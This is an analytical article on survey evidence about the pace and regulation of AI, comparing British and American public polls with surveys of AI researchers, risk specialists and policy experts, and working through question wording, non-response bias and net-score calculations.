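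Perrigo reports that 74% of people in the same poll supported giving the legal powers of a regulator to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models but can't compel them to change anything. Eleven months later, Diffusion asked people what they thought of the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and 54% had no opinion. Many of the 74% were presumably endorsing the idea of a regulator while knowing little about this particular body.

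### Support for binding rules

British polls agree much more on regulation, whoever funds them. The national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute has one of the better samples. Its latest wave, from November 2024, used a probability panel, as NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains. Of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The figure was 62% in the previous wave, conducted in 2022 before ChatGPT's release.

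Comfort is an indirect measure of support for regulation. The 72% leaves out people who dislike AI so much that no law would reassure them, though they may want the strictest laws. When the same survey asked a more direct question, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of harmful AI products, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*.

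Diffusion describes its result as the latest point in a rise over several years, from 62% to 72% to 85%, but the 85% comes from a different question. That question asked whether the UK needs stronger laws to make AI safe or should rely on voluntary industry guidelines (10% chose the guidelines). The rise from 62% to 72% is real, but the change of question could account for all of the further rise to 85%.

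Diffusion did better with a set of forced-choice questions, in which people picked one of two positions or said they weren't sure. In one, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, 10% trusted leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, and 11% were not sure. This format avoids the problem of people agreeing with everything, but the question still gave opponents of new rules a poor option. Someone who thinks existing consumer and product-safety law is good enough would not describe that view as trusting the companies.

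In the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll, 82% of respondents supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of tools found to cause harm. Only 1% said independent regulation of AI was "not at all" important.

As one would expect, polls for organisations that want Britain to adopt AI faster show somewhat less enthusiasm for regulation. ITIF found that 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. But in the same poll, 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content immediately, and 70% wanted AI companies to be legally accountable for negative outcomes. At least 32% must have wanted both immediate labelling and caution about new laws, so the support for caution can't mean that most people want AI left alone. The Tony Blair Institute, which promotes AI adoption,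 commissioned an Ipsos poll in June 2025. According to Diffusion, a majority thought that the government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for ensuring that AI is safe.

Party politics seems to matter little to support for regulating AI. In the British Social Attitudes survey, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that support was equally high on the left and the right, and they suggest that digital skills and income may matter more. But Diffusion found that 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British surveys, describes broad support for regulation in both countries but little faith in either companies or governments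 to carry it out alone.

### Age, education and use of AI

The published breakdowns mostly cover worry about AI rather than views on its pace. In Diffusion's survey, 78% of people aged 55 and over were concerned about AI's future, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24 and 58% of those aged 35 to 44. In June 2026, however, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found no differences between age groups in the share who think AI brings more risks than benefits, although 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with only 16% of those aged 70 and over.

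American polls conflict over age in much the same way, and again older people looked more worried in the poll from YouGov's opt-in panel. But the choice of question probably matters at least as much as the panel. The Tony Blair Institute's poll drew its 3,727 respondents from a probability panel, and the data tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) still imply that 43% of retired people saw AI as a risk to the economy and 16% as an opportunity, compared with 34% and 27% of full-time employees. Retired people may well be more pessimistic about what AI will do for the economy or for them without thinking that its risks outweigh its benefits overall.

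Graduates were somewhat less concerned than non-graduates in Diffusion's survey (63% against 72%). Of people who had tried an AI tool, 31% were excited about AI's future, compared with 11% of those who hadn't, though enthusiasts are also more likely to try the tools in the first place. In DSIT's survey, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, while 48% told pollsters in April 2026 that they would rather avoid AI, according to *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) by The Policy Institute at King's College London, so many reluctant people must be using it too.

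Diffusion makes a stronger claim, that knowing about AI may make people more worried. Part of its case rests on six "mindsets" into which it sorts the population. In three of them more than 80% of people have used AI, yet concern ranges from 27% among "Market Optimists" to 81% among "Pragmatic Sceptics". But Diffusion built the mindsets partly from people's answers about concern, excitement and pace, so the groups were bound to differ in how worried they are. The same applies to its finding that 89% of "Alarmed Populists" think AI is moving too fast while 54% of Market Optimists think the pace is about right. These figures show that some people who use AI are worried, but not that using it or knowing about it made them so.

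### How many people don't know

In each of Diffusion's six forced-choice questions, between 11% and 16% of people were not sure. People were no more likely to be unsure about halting risky AI systems than about letting children use AI tools, which suggests that halting risky systems isn't too technical a subject for most people to have a preference, even if it is a weak one.

The best evidence on "don't know" answers comes from the ONS, which has put the same question about risks and benefits to random samples since November 2023. The latest round had 3,510 respondents and a response rate of 40%, although that rate flatters the survey, because the ONS drew the sample from people who had already completed one of its earlier surveys. The share answering "don't know" fell from 12% in November 2023 to 10% in August 2024 and 5% in June 2026. Between the last two of those dates, the share seeing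 more risks than benefits rose from 25% to 38%. (When O’Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2024, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.)

At least 8 points of that 13-point rise in "more risks" must have come from people who used to think the benefits at least matched the risks. The share saying "don't know" fell by 5 points, so people making up their minds can explain at most 5 of the 13.

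Still, 38% is far below the 65% who told YouGov six months earlier that AI was developing too fast. If both figures are roughly right, at least a quarter of British adults think AI is moving too fast but not that it does more harm than good. The largest group in the ONS survey, at 43%, thought the benefits and risks were equal, and they could reasonably want more time to get the balance right.

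## Reading surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are much more evenly divided than the public on the speed of AI. The clearest evidence comes from an October 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked what speed would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", if it changed equally for every AI project in the world. Of those who picked a speed, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% "current speed", 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

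About 80% of respondents wanted little or no change, choosing the current speed or the option on either side of it. Among the rest, more chose "much faster" than "much slower". The average answer was about +0.15 on a scale from −2 ("much slower") to +2 ("much faster"), and the net slower score was about −4. Both are very slightly on the faster side.

Respondents had to assume that the speed of every project changed equally, so their answers describe how they feel about a worldwide change that nobody can evade. A researcher who chose "somewhat slower" might still oppose a law that slowed only American companies, or might find slower progress reassuring but not trust any government to bring it about. The question also had no "don't know" option. Grace and colleagues left out 29 people who answered "other", but some who chose "current speed" may have had no preference.

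"Current speed" meant the speed in 2023. Of the respondents, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. A researcher who was content with the pace in October 2023 and thinks AI has accelerated since could now answer "slower" without having changed their mind. The survey is easy to mistake for a newer one because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered.

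### Expecting danger without wanting a slowdown

The survey's numbers on extinction made headlines. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

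At least 23% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more but did not prefer slower progress. That minimum is the difference between the 58% who gave a chance that high and the 35% who preferred slower progress.

This is consistent, because the case for slowing depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Let $p$ be the probability of extinction at the current speed and $q$ the probability at a slower one. If extinction would kill $N$ people, and the delay to useful inventions would cost $D$ lives, slowing saves lives on balance only if

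$$(p-q)N > D.$$

Two researchers can agree that AI poses a 5% risk of human extinction and still disagree about whether to slow its development. Suppose the first thinks slowing would cut the risk to 4.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation. But this researcher also expects AI to produce medical advances that save 2 million lives a year, and thinks slowing would delay them by five years. The delay would mean 10 million more deaths, so the first researcher prefers the current speed. The second thinks slowing would cut the risk to 4%, saving 80 million lives in expectation, and strongly favors it. These numbers are invented and ignore future generations. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for slowing.

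Timing may matter too, because the pace question covered the next five years while the question about outcomes had no deadline. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so many of them probably saw little use in slowing down before 2028. This fits their answers about a safety problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an advanced AI does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Although 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

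Researchers who worry about AI may also prefer another remedy. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. At least half of the respondents who wanted more safety research did not choose slower progress. However, safety research was easy to support because the question did not mention what society would have to give up to fund it.

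All these are reasons that a researcher could have. The percentages can't show how many researchers actually had them.

### Whether to develop AI "as quickly as possible"

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers whether they agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% agreed and about four in ten disagreed. The remaining respondents, roughly three in ten, took neither side.

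The team analysed 4,260 responses from a broader population than Grace and colleagues sampled. Anyone who had posted a paper in the four AI-related categories since 2020 could receive an invitation, including scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study the technology. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Universities or research organisations employed 77% of them. The survey was only in English, and its response rate was 7.6%. It may well over-represent people who like to give opinions about AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some bias of this kind.

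The four in ten who disagreed with the UCL statement are not comparable with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because someone who likes the current speed, or even a slightly higher one, has good reason to reject "as quickly as possible". The 62% in the 2023 survey who chose the current speed or a slower one would all have to reject the statement if they took it literally. Agreement with the statement was 29%, although only 16% had wanted "much faster" progress the year before.

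The UCL sample may have been keener on speed. More probably, some respondents read "as quickly as possible" as "as quickly as we safely can", and some who chose the neutral option would have picked a speed if required to. The UCL item can't be converted into a net slower score because it offered no slower option, but it does show that a minority of researchers want AI developed at full speed.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI without wanting it developed as quickly as possible. In the UCL survey, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, so at least 25% of all respondents must have held that view without agreeing that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

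Fear and support for speed can also go together. About half of respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think it inevitable). The people in this group who want speed may not be the same people who fear catastrophe. But believing that very powerful AI is coming seems to make researchers both keener on developing it and more worried about it, which is another reason not to infer their views on speed from their views on risk.

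### The dispute over framing

Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey when its results appeared, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions reflected the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that the survey should have carefully analysed particular risks instead of concentrating on "How much should we worry?"

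Dietterich's most specific complaint was about the questions that told respondents to assume somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Not every AI researcher believes this, and he argued that almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in extinction risks.

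Katja Grace, the lead author, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. On the funding, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

The survey's design better addresses Dietterich's specific complaint. Besides the question about outcomes, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and did not assume high-level machine intelligence. The medians for the three questions were 5% or 10%, so removing the assumption did not lower the estimates. The defence is incomplete because every respondent also answered the outcomes question, which contains the assumption and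 may have influenced their other answers.

Critics also doubted that the right people had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had. The median respondent in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues had worked in their area for five years, which suggests a fairly junior sample. But the preprint also reports that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

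That last figure also supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents were doing any careful risk analysis, since people who have not thought much about a subject can hardly be doing so. Their estimates may depend heavily on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen example odds of other rare events. They think researchers may be less susceptible to this effect, but don't rule it out. It is safer to read the 5% as "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" than as a measurement.

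The charge of alarmism matters less for the question about speed, which offered as many faster options as slower ones and did not mention risk. If the rest of the survey did frighten respondents, it presumably pushed some of them towards "slower", and the true share who wanted slower progress would be below 35%. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap between researchers and the public, so Dietterich's objection can't explain it.

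### Greatest worries and probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

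The 3% figure partly reflects how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team used 51 categories, and with so many, any single worry will look rare. Adding together existential risk (3%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use. This is an upper limit, because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly combine four kinds of misuse and get nearly 25%. Worry about how people will use AI is thus about twice as common as worry about advanced AI itself, a much smaller difference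 than the headline figures suggest.

Hardly anyone gave speed as their greatest worry. Rapid development accounted for 1.6% of answers, and 1.0% worried that progress might stall or pause.

The low share of researchers who name existential risk as their top worry is compatible with a median estimated probability of 5%. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% can still name misinformation as the greater worry because they are almost certain that AI will spread it. Homeowners may similarly worry more about damp than fire, yet still insure against fire. Grace and colleagues' respondents showed the same priorities when they rated 11 scenarios. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

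American voters gave a similar pair of answers in 2026, when 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but only 6% named it among their top two issues. In both groups, the ranking shows what concerns people most, and the probability shows what they think could happen. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% therefore doesn't mean that the other 97% dismiss extinction, and Grace and colleagues' 5% doesn't mean that researchers worry about it much. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also reports that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

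### The age of the surveys

Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The 2023 survey is now more than three years old, and Tech Brew points out that even the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The respondents to both surveys had not seen today's AI agents.

Earlier surveys in Grace and colleagues' series give some indication of which opinions change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share wanting more safety research rose by only 2 points. So researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it. The pace question was new in 2023, so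 there is no trend from which to judge whether researchers have since moved towards the public's view or stayed where they were.

The survey in which 70% opposed a pause in research came slightly later. According to The Decoder, it was part of an AAAI study carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 67% of its 475 respondents were academics and 53% were in North America. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. At least 47% must have held both views. These researchers want caution in what the field builds but do not want research to stop, and the survey does not show whether they would accept a slower pace.

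### Policy and risk specialists

More recent studies have questioned other kinds of expert. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report on a Council on Foreign Relations survey that asked foreign policy experts for predictions about 2035. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, worked with 272 specialists in AI risk and governance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. None of the three asked about preferred speed the way the 2023 survey did, but each produced a result that bears on it.

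| Study | Who counted as an expert | Date | Result closest to the question of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 35% preferred slower progress, 39% faster |
| UCL survey, figures from Tech Brew | Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | 29% wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible"; about 40% disagreed |
| Field and colleagues | Researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, many with work on self-improving AI | August–September 2025 | 17 of 25 feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it |
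| Saeri and colleagues | People with experience or publications in AI risk and governance | September–November 2025 | Competitive racing had a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years |
| Brandt and Segal | Foreign policy experts | Published 2026 | 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI |

The specialists sound much more alarmed than the researchers, partly because of who they are. People often go into AI risk because they already think the risks are serious. Saeri and colleagues also recruited partly through a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general. But specialists have also studied the subject more closely, so their alarm may be partly justified. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.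 That difference is smaller, but it could have the same two explanations.

The foreign policy experts' 5% is a forecast about whether governments will keep up with AI. Governments could do so if AI slowed down or if they became faster, and an expert who expects them to fail may favour either remedy or neither. More than 70% of these experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, but someone who opposes any slowdown could make the same bleak prediction.

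Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as now.

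That number measures something different from the AI researchers' 5%, although it looks far worse. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights. The financial threshold is very low compared with human extinction. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. An expert could put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 20% and the chance of extinction at almost nothing.

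The risk most relevant to speed is "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 16.6% under current practice and about 7% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI's risks. This implies that they think racing is dangerous but that the danger can be reduced. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify what those efforts would be, and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. Some may have had an agreed slowdown in mind, and others only safety tests and liability laws.

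The interviews come closest to showing how people who fear rapid progress think about limits on it. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, including people who had written about self-improving AI and others recommended by earlier participants. Of the 25 who agreed, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and most of the researchers had already thought about the subject, so that proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole, and the reasons they gave are more informative.

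Of the 25 researchers, 17 raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. One researcher at an AI company argued that a fixed limit might soon look silly, and that by banning further progress "we may be actively harming ourselves". Another worried that limits might be set too early and hold back useful work, or too late to be of any use. Several doubted that anyone could check whether companies were complying. Almost all the researchers supported more transparency, for example a duty on companies to report how far they had automated their own research. Such reports would not slow development by themselves, but governments could use them to judge whether they had reason to slow it.

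## Putting both groups on the same question

The simplest way to compare the public with AI researchers is to subtract one group's net slower score from the other's. In Pew's February 2026 poll, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, a score of +61. Among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster, a score of about −4. By this measure, the two groups are about 65 points apart.

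The subtraction ignores several differences between the surveys, and correcting for them doesn't always shrink the gap. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% of Americans chose, while every researcher in the other figure picked a speed. Leaving out the undecided raises Pew's "too fast" share from 63% to 75% and the public's score to +73, so the gap grows to about 76 points. If the undecided would all have said the pace was about right, the public's score would stay at +61. The true score is probably between +61 and +73.

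The wording differs too. Pew asked about AI's current pace, whereas Grace and colleagues asked which worldwide speed would make researchers most hopeful about humanity's future. Dana, the imaginary nurse, would think of the hospital's two new systems and tell Pew that AI is advancing too quickly. Asked about humanity's future, Dana might think of the drugs that AI helps chemists find and choose the current speed. But assuming a worldwide change also removes the worry about China, which should make "slower" easier to choose. It isn't clear which way the wording shifts answers overall.

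A bigger problem is that the researchers answered 28 months before the public did. Suppose AI has since accelerated by one step on the researchers' five-step scale, and no researcher has changed their mind about the ideal speed. Everyone who liked the speed of 2023 would now prefer slower progress. Those who wanted "somewhat faster" would be satisfied with the current speed, and only the 16% who wanted "much faster" would still want faster progress. That makes 62% for slower and 16% for faster, a score of +46. Nobody knows whether researchers' answers have moved like this, but if they have, the difference in dates explains 50 points of the apparent gap. Researchers would still be 15 points below the public, or 27 with the undecided left out.

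In the summer of 2023, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 51% said so a year later. A comparison made entirely in 2023 would therefore probably have shown a wide gap as well.

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers worldwide, while Pew surveyed Americans. Opinions about AI may differ between countries for reasons unrelated to expertise, so a fairer comparison would use researchers who live in the United States.

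### What chance and non-response could do

Sampling error is small by comparison. AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 people had a margin of 2.9 points, instead of the 2.1 that a simple random sample would give. Turning the formula for the margin round gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.029}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}142$$

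The poll is therefore about as precise as a purely random sample of 1,150 people. AP-NORC rounds its margin of error, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 1,180. A net score is less certain than a single percentage because both of its parts can be off. The margin of error for AP-NORC's +56 is about 3.7 points, far smaller than the 60-point gap between that score and the researchers' −4.

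Non-response could do far more damage. Let $s$ be the share of respondents who want slower progress, and suppose that such people are $k$ times as likely to answer the survey as everybody else. The true share is then

$$t = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

About 35% of the researchers who answered wanted slower progress. The true share would be 21% if researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, and 52% if they were half as likely. With a 15% response rate, either case is possible, so the survey alone doesn't establish that fewer than half of AI researchers want slower progress. But Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias, which makes these extremes less likely.

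Nonresponse bias in the researcher survey would have to be very large to explain the whole gap with the public by itself. If 75% of researchers want slower progress, the other 25% must have been five to six times as likely to respond. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 7% of those who want slower progress would have answered, compared with 39% of the rest. The survey's vague invitation is unlikely to have produced such a difference.

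A smaller bias could explain the gap if it ran in opposite directions in the two surveys. If worried members of the public were 2.4 times as likely to respond as others, and worried researchers were less likely to respond by the same factor, the true share would be about 56% in both groups. Pew's cumulative response rate of 3% makes a bias of this size possible, although it would have to persist after weighting by age, education, party and many other characteristics. It is also hard to see why worry about AI would make the public more willing to answer surveys and researchers less willing. Non-response probably makes the size of the gap uncertain by tens of points but does not create it.

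### The same questions in 2024

Asking both groups the same question works better than adjusting the results of two unlike surveys. Pew Research Center did this in 2024, though not about the pace of AI. It surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel between 12 and 18 August, and 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October. All the experts lived in the United States, which avoids comparing the American public with experts worldwide.

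The response rate for the experts was 12% by Pew's count, which includes 444 people whose email addresses it never found. The first 600 invitations, sent in August, brought very few answers, so Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on 400 people before offering it to everyone. The new invitation emphasised the importance of the topic, which may have attracted experts with strong opinions about AI.

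| Question | Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of AI on the US over the next 20 years | Very or somewhat positive | 17% | 56% |
| | Equally positive and negative | 33% | 23% |
| | Very or somewhat negative | 35% | 15% |
| | Not sure | 16% | 6% |
| Feeling about the increased use of AI in daily life | More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| | Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
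| | More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Greater worry about US government regulation of AI's use | It will go too far | 21% | 28% |
| | It will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| | Not sure | 21% | 16% |

Subtracting negative from positive answers about AI's impact gives −18 for the public and +41 for the experts, a difference of 59 points. On excitement and concern, the difference is 72 points. Both gaps are as large as the naive gap on pace, and differences in wording or date cannot explain them.

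Part of the gap exists because the experts were mostly men, and men were more optimistic than women in both groups. The published percentages imply that only about a quarter of the experts were women. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected a positive impact, a gap of 41 points. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%, a gap of 24 points. If half of the experts had been women who answered like those in the sample, about 50% of experts would have been positive instead of 56%. So roughly six of the 39 points between experts and the public come from the experts' sex rather than their expertise. Other differences, such as income, may account for more, but the published tables don't include enough data to repeat the calculation for them.

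Experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's effects in some areas but not others. Pew also asked about particular areas of life, putting each question to half of each sample, and 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. For school education, the figures were 61% of experts and 24% of the public. But only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections, and more experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) expected harm. Similar shares of the two groups were extremely or very concerned that people would get inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and that AI would make biased decisions (55% of each). The public was much more concerned about people losing touch with one another (57%, compared with 37% of experts). There were also wide gaps on jobs and personal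 benefit, and smaller ones on confidence in companies and government.

### Near-agreement that rules will fall short

On regulation, the 2-point difference between 58% and 56% is well within sampling error, but it might still be misleading because more of the public was unsure. Unsure responses can hide a difference between the groups. On another Pew Research Center question, 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but 26% of the public was unsure, against 4% of experts. The agreement mostly disappears among those with an opinion, of whom about 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control.

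The two groups still largely agree on regulation when the undecided are excluded. On that basis, 73% of the public and 67% of experts worried more about too little regulation than too much. With the undecided included, experts were 7 points more likely than the public to fear that government would go too far. The balance of opinion favored "not far enough" by 37 points among the public and 28 among experts, a difference larger than chance would easily produce. But that 9-point difference is much smaller than the differences of 59 points on impact and 72 on excitement.

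Experts' worry about weak regulation doesn't come mainly from pessimism about AI. Only 15% expected AI to harm the country, so at least 41% of all experts worried that government would do too little to regulate it without expecting that harm. This suggests that people can welcome a technology and still want more rules for it, as with cars or medicines.

However, the answer "not go far enough" depends on both the rules a person wants and the rules they expect, so it doesn't measure how much regulation they want. An expert who wants companies to publish safety tests, and expects Congress to pass nothing, gives the same answer as a member of the public who wants the government to license every large model. The question is also about the *use* of AI, so the answers don't show whether either group would accept rules that slow its development. Both groups answered before the November 2024 presidential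 election, and their expectations of Washington may have changed since then.

### British comparisons of risk and benefit

A second matched comparison comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who asked AI researchers some of the questions from the 2023 ONS survey of the British public. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, while 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

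The team warns against reading the comparison too precisely, since the researchers came from all over the world, though it found no substantial divergence between those working in Britain and the rest. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024. Using the ONS figure for that August instead, which was 25%, narrows the gap from 19 points to 16.

The groups disagreed most about whether AI would do any good. In the ONS survey, 36% of the public did not believe that it could have a positive impact on people's lives, while less than 1% of researchers agreed with a similar statement. But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact. People who choose the same harms may not fear them equally,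 but the lists give little support to the idea that the public's worries are less realistic than the researchers'.

A separate survey, by Bao and colleagues, suggests how people can agree about harms and disagree about the balance. The team compared 2,352 AI scientists with the public using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, the results were as follows:

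| Segment | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be in this group, and only one in five scientists was simply positive. An ambivalent scientist could tell Pew that AI will be good for the country and also worry that regulation will fall short. The largest group of the public was "ambiguous", a label that suggests views without a clear direction. If so, many members of the public have not settled on a view of AI's risks and benefits, which fits how much their answers about pauses and bans depend on the alternatives offered.

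The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers choose how many of the groups found by the software to keep and what to call them, and different choices would give different percentages. The survey of scientists also had a response rate of only 8%.

### Policies for AI that could feel

None of these comparisons asked both groups about restricting AI development. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did, but only for AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that perceive the world and have feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from their own point of view. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults what governments and developers should do about such systems.

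The researchers came from the list that Grace and colleagues had compiled for their own survey, so the study surveyed the same population that produced the score of −4, only seven months later. The public sample came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the invitation described the topic only as related to AI.

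Each respondent saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so each result below comes from about 260 researchers and 380 members of the public. The last column compares the two groups' net agreement, which is the percentage agreeing minus the percentage disagreeing. Differences below about 13 points could easily be due to chance.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers agree / disagree | Public agree / disagree | Difference in net agreement |
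|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 15% / 66% | 31% / 41% | 42 points |
| Governments should discourage its development and deployment | 24% / 55% | 41% / 27% | 45 points |
| Governments should encourage its development and deployment | 29% / 39% | 24% / 48% | 14 points |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% / 40% | 66% / 17% | 47 points |
| Governments should do nothing, now or later | 11% / 78% | 13% / 70% | 11 points |
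| Developers should never build it | 17% / 59% | 41% / 31% | 51 points |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% / 20% | 85% / 4% | 32 points |

Of these policies, discouraging development is the closest to slowing it. The public favoured this policy on balance and the researchers opposed it, a gap of 45 points. This is still wide, but narrower than the 65-point gap in the naive comparison.

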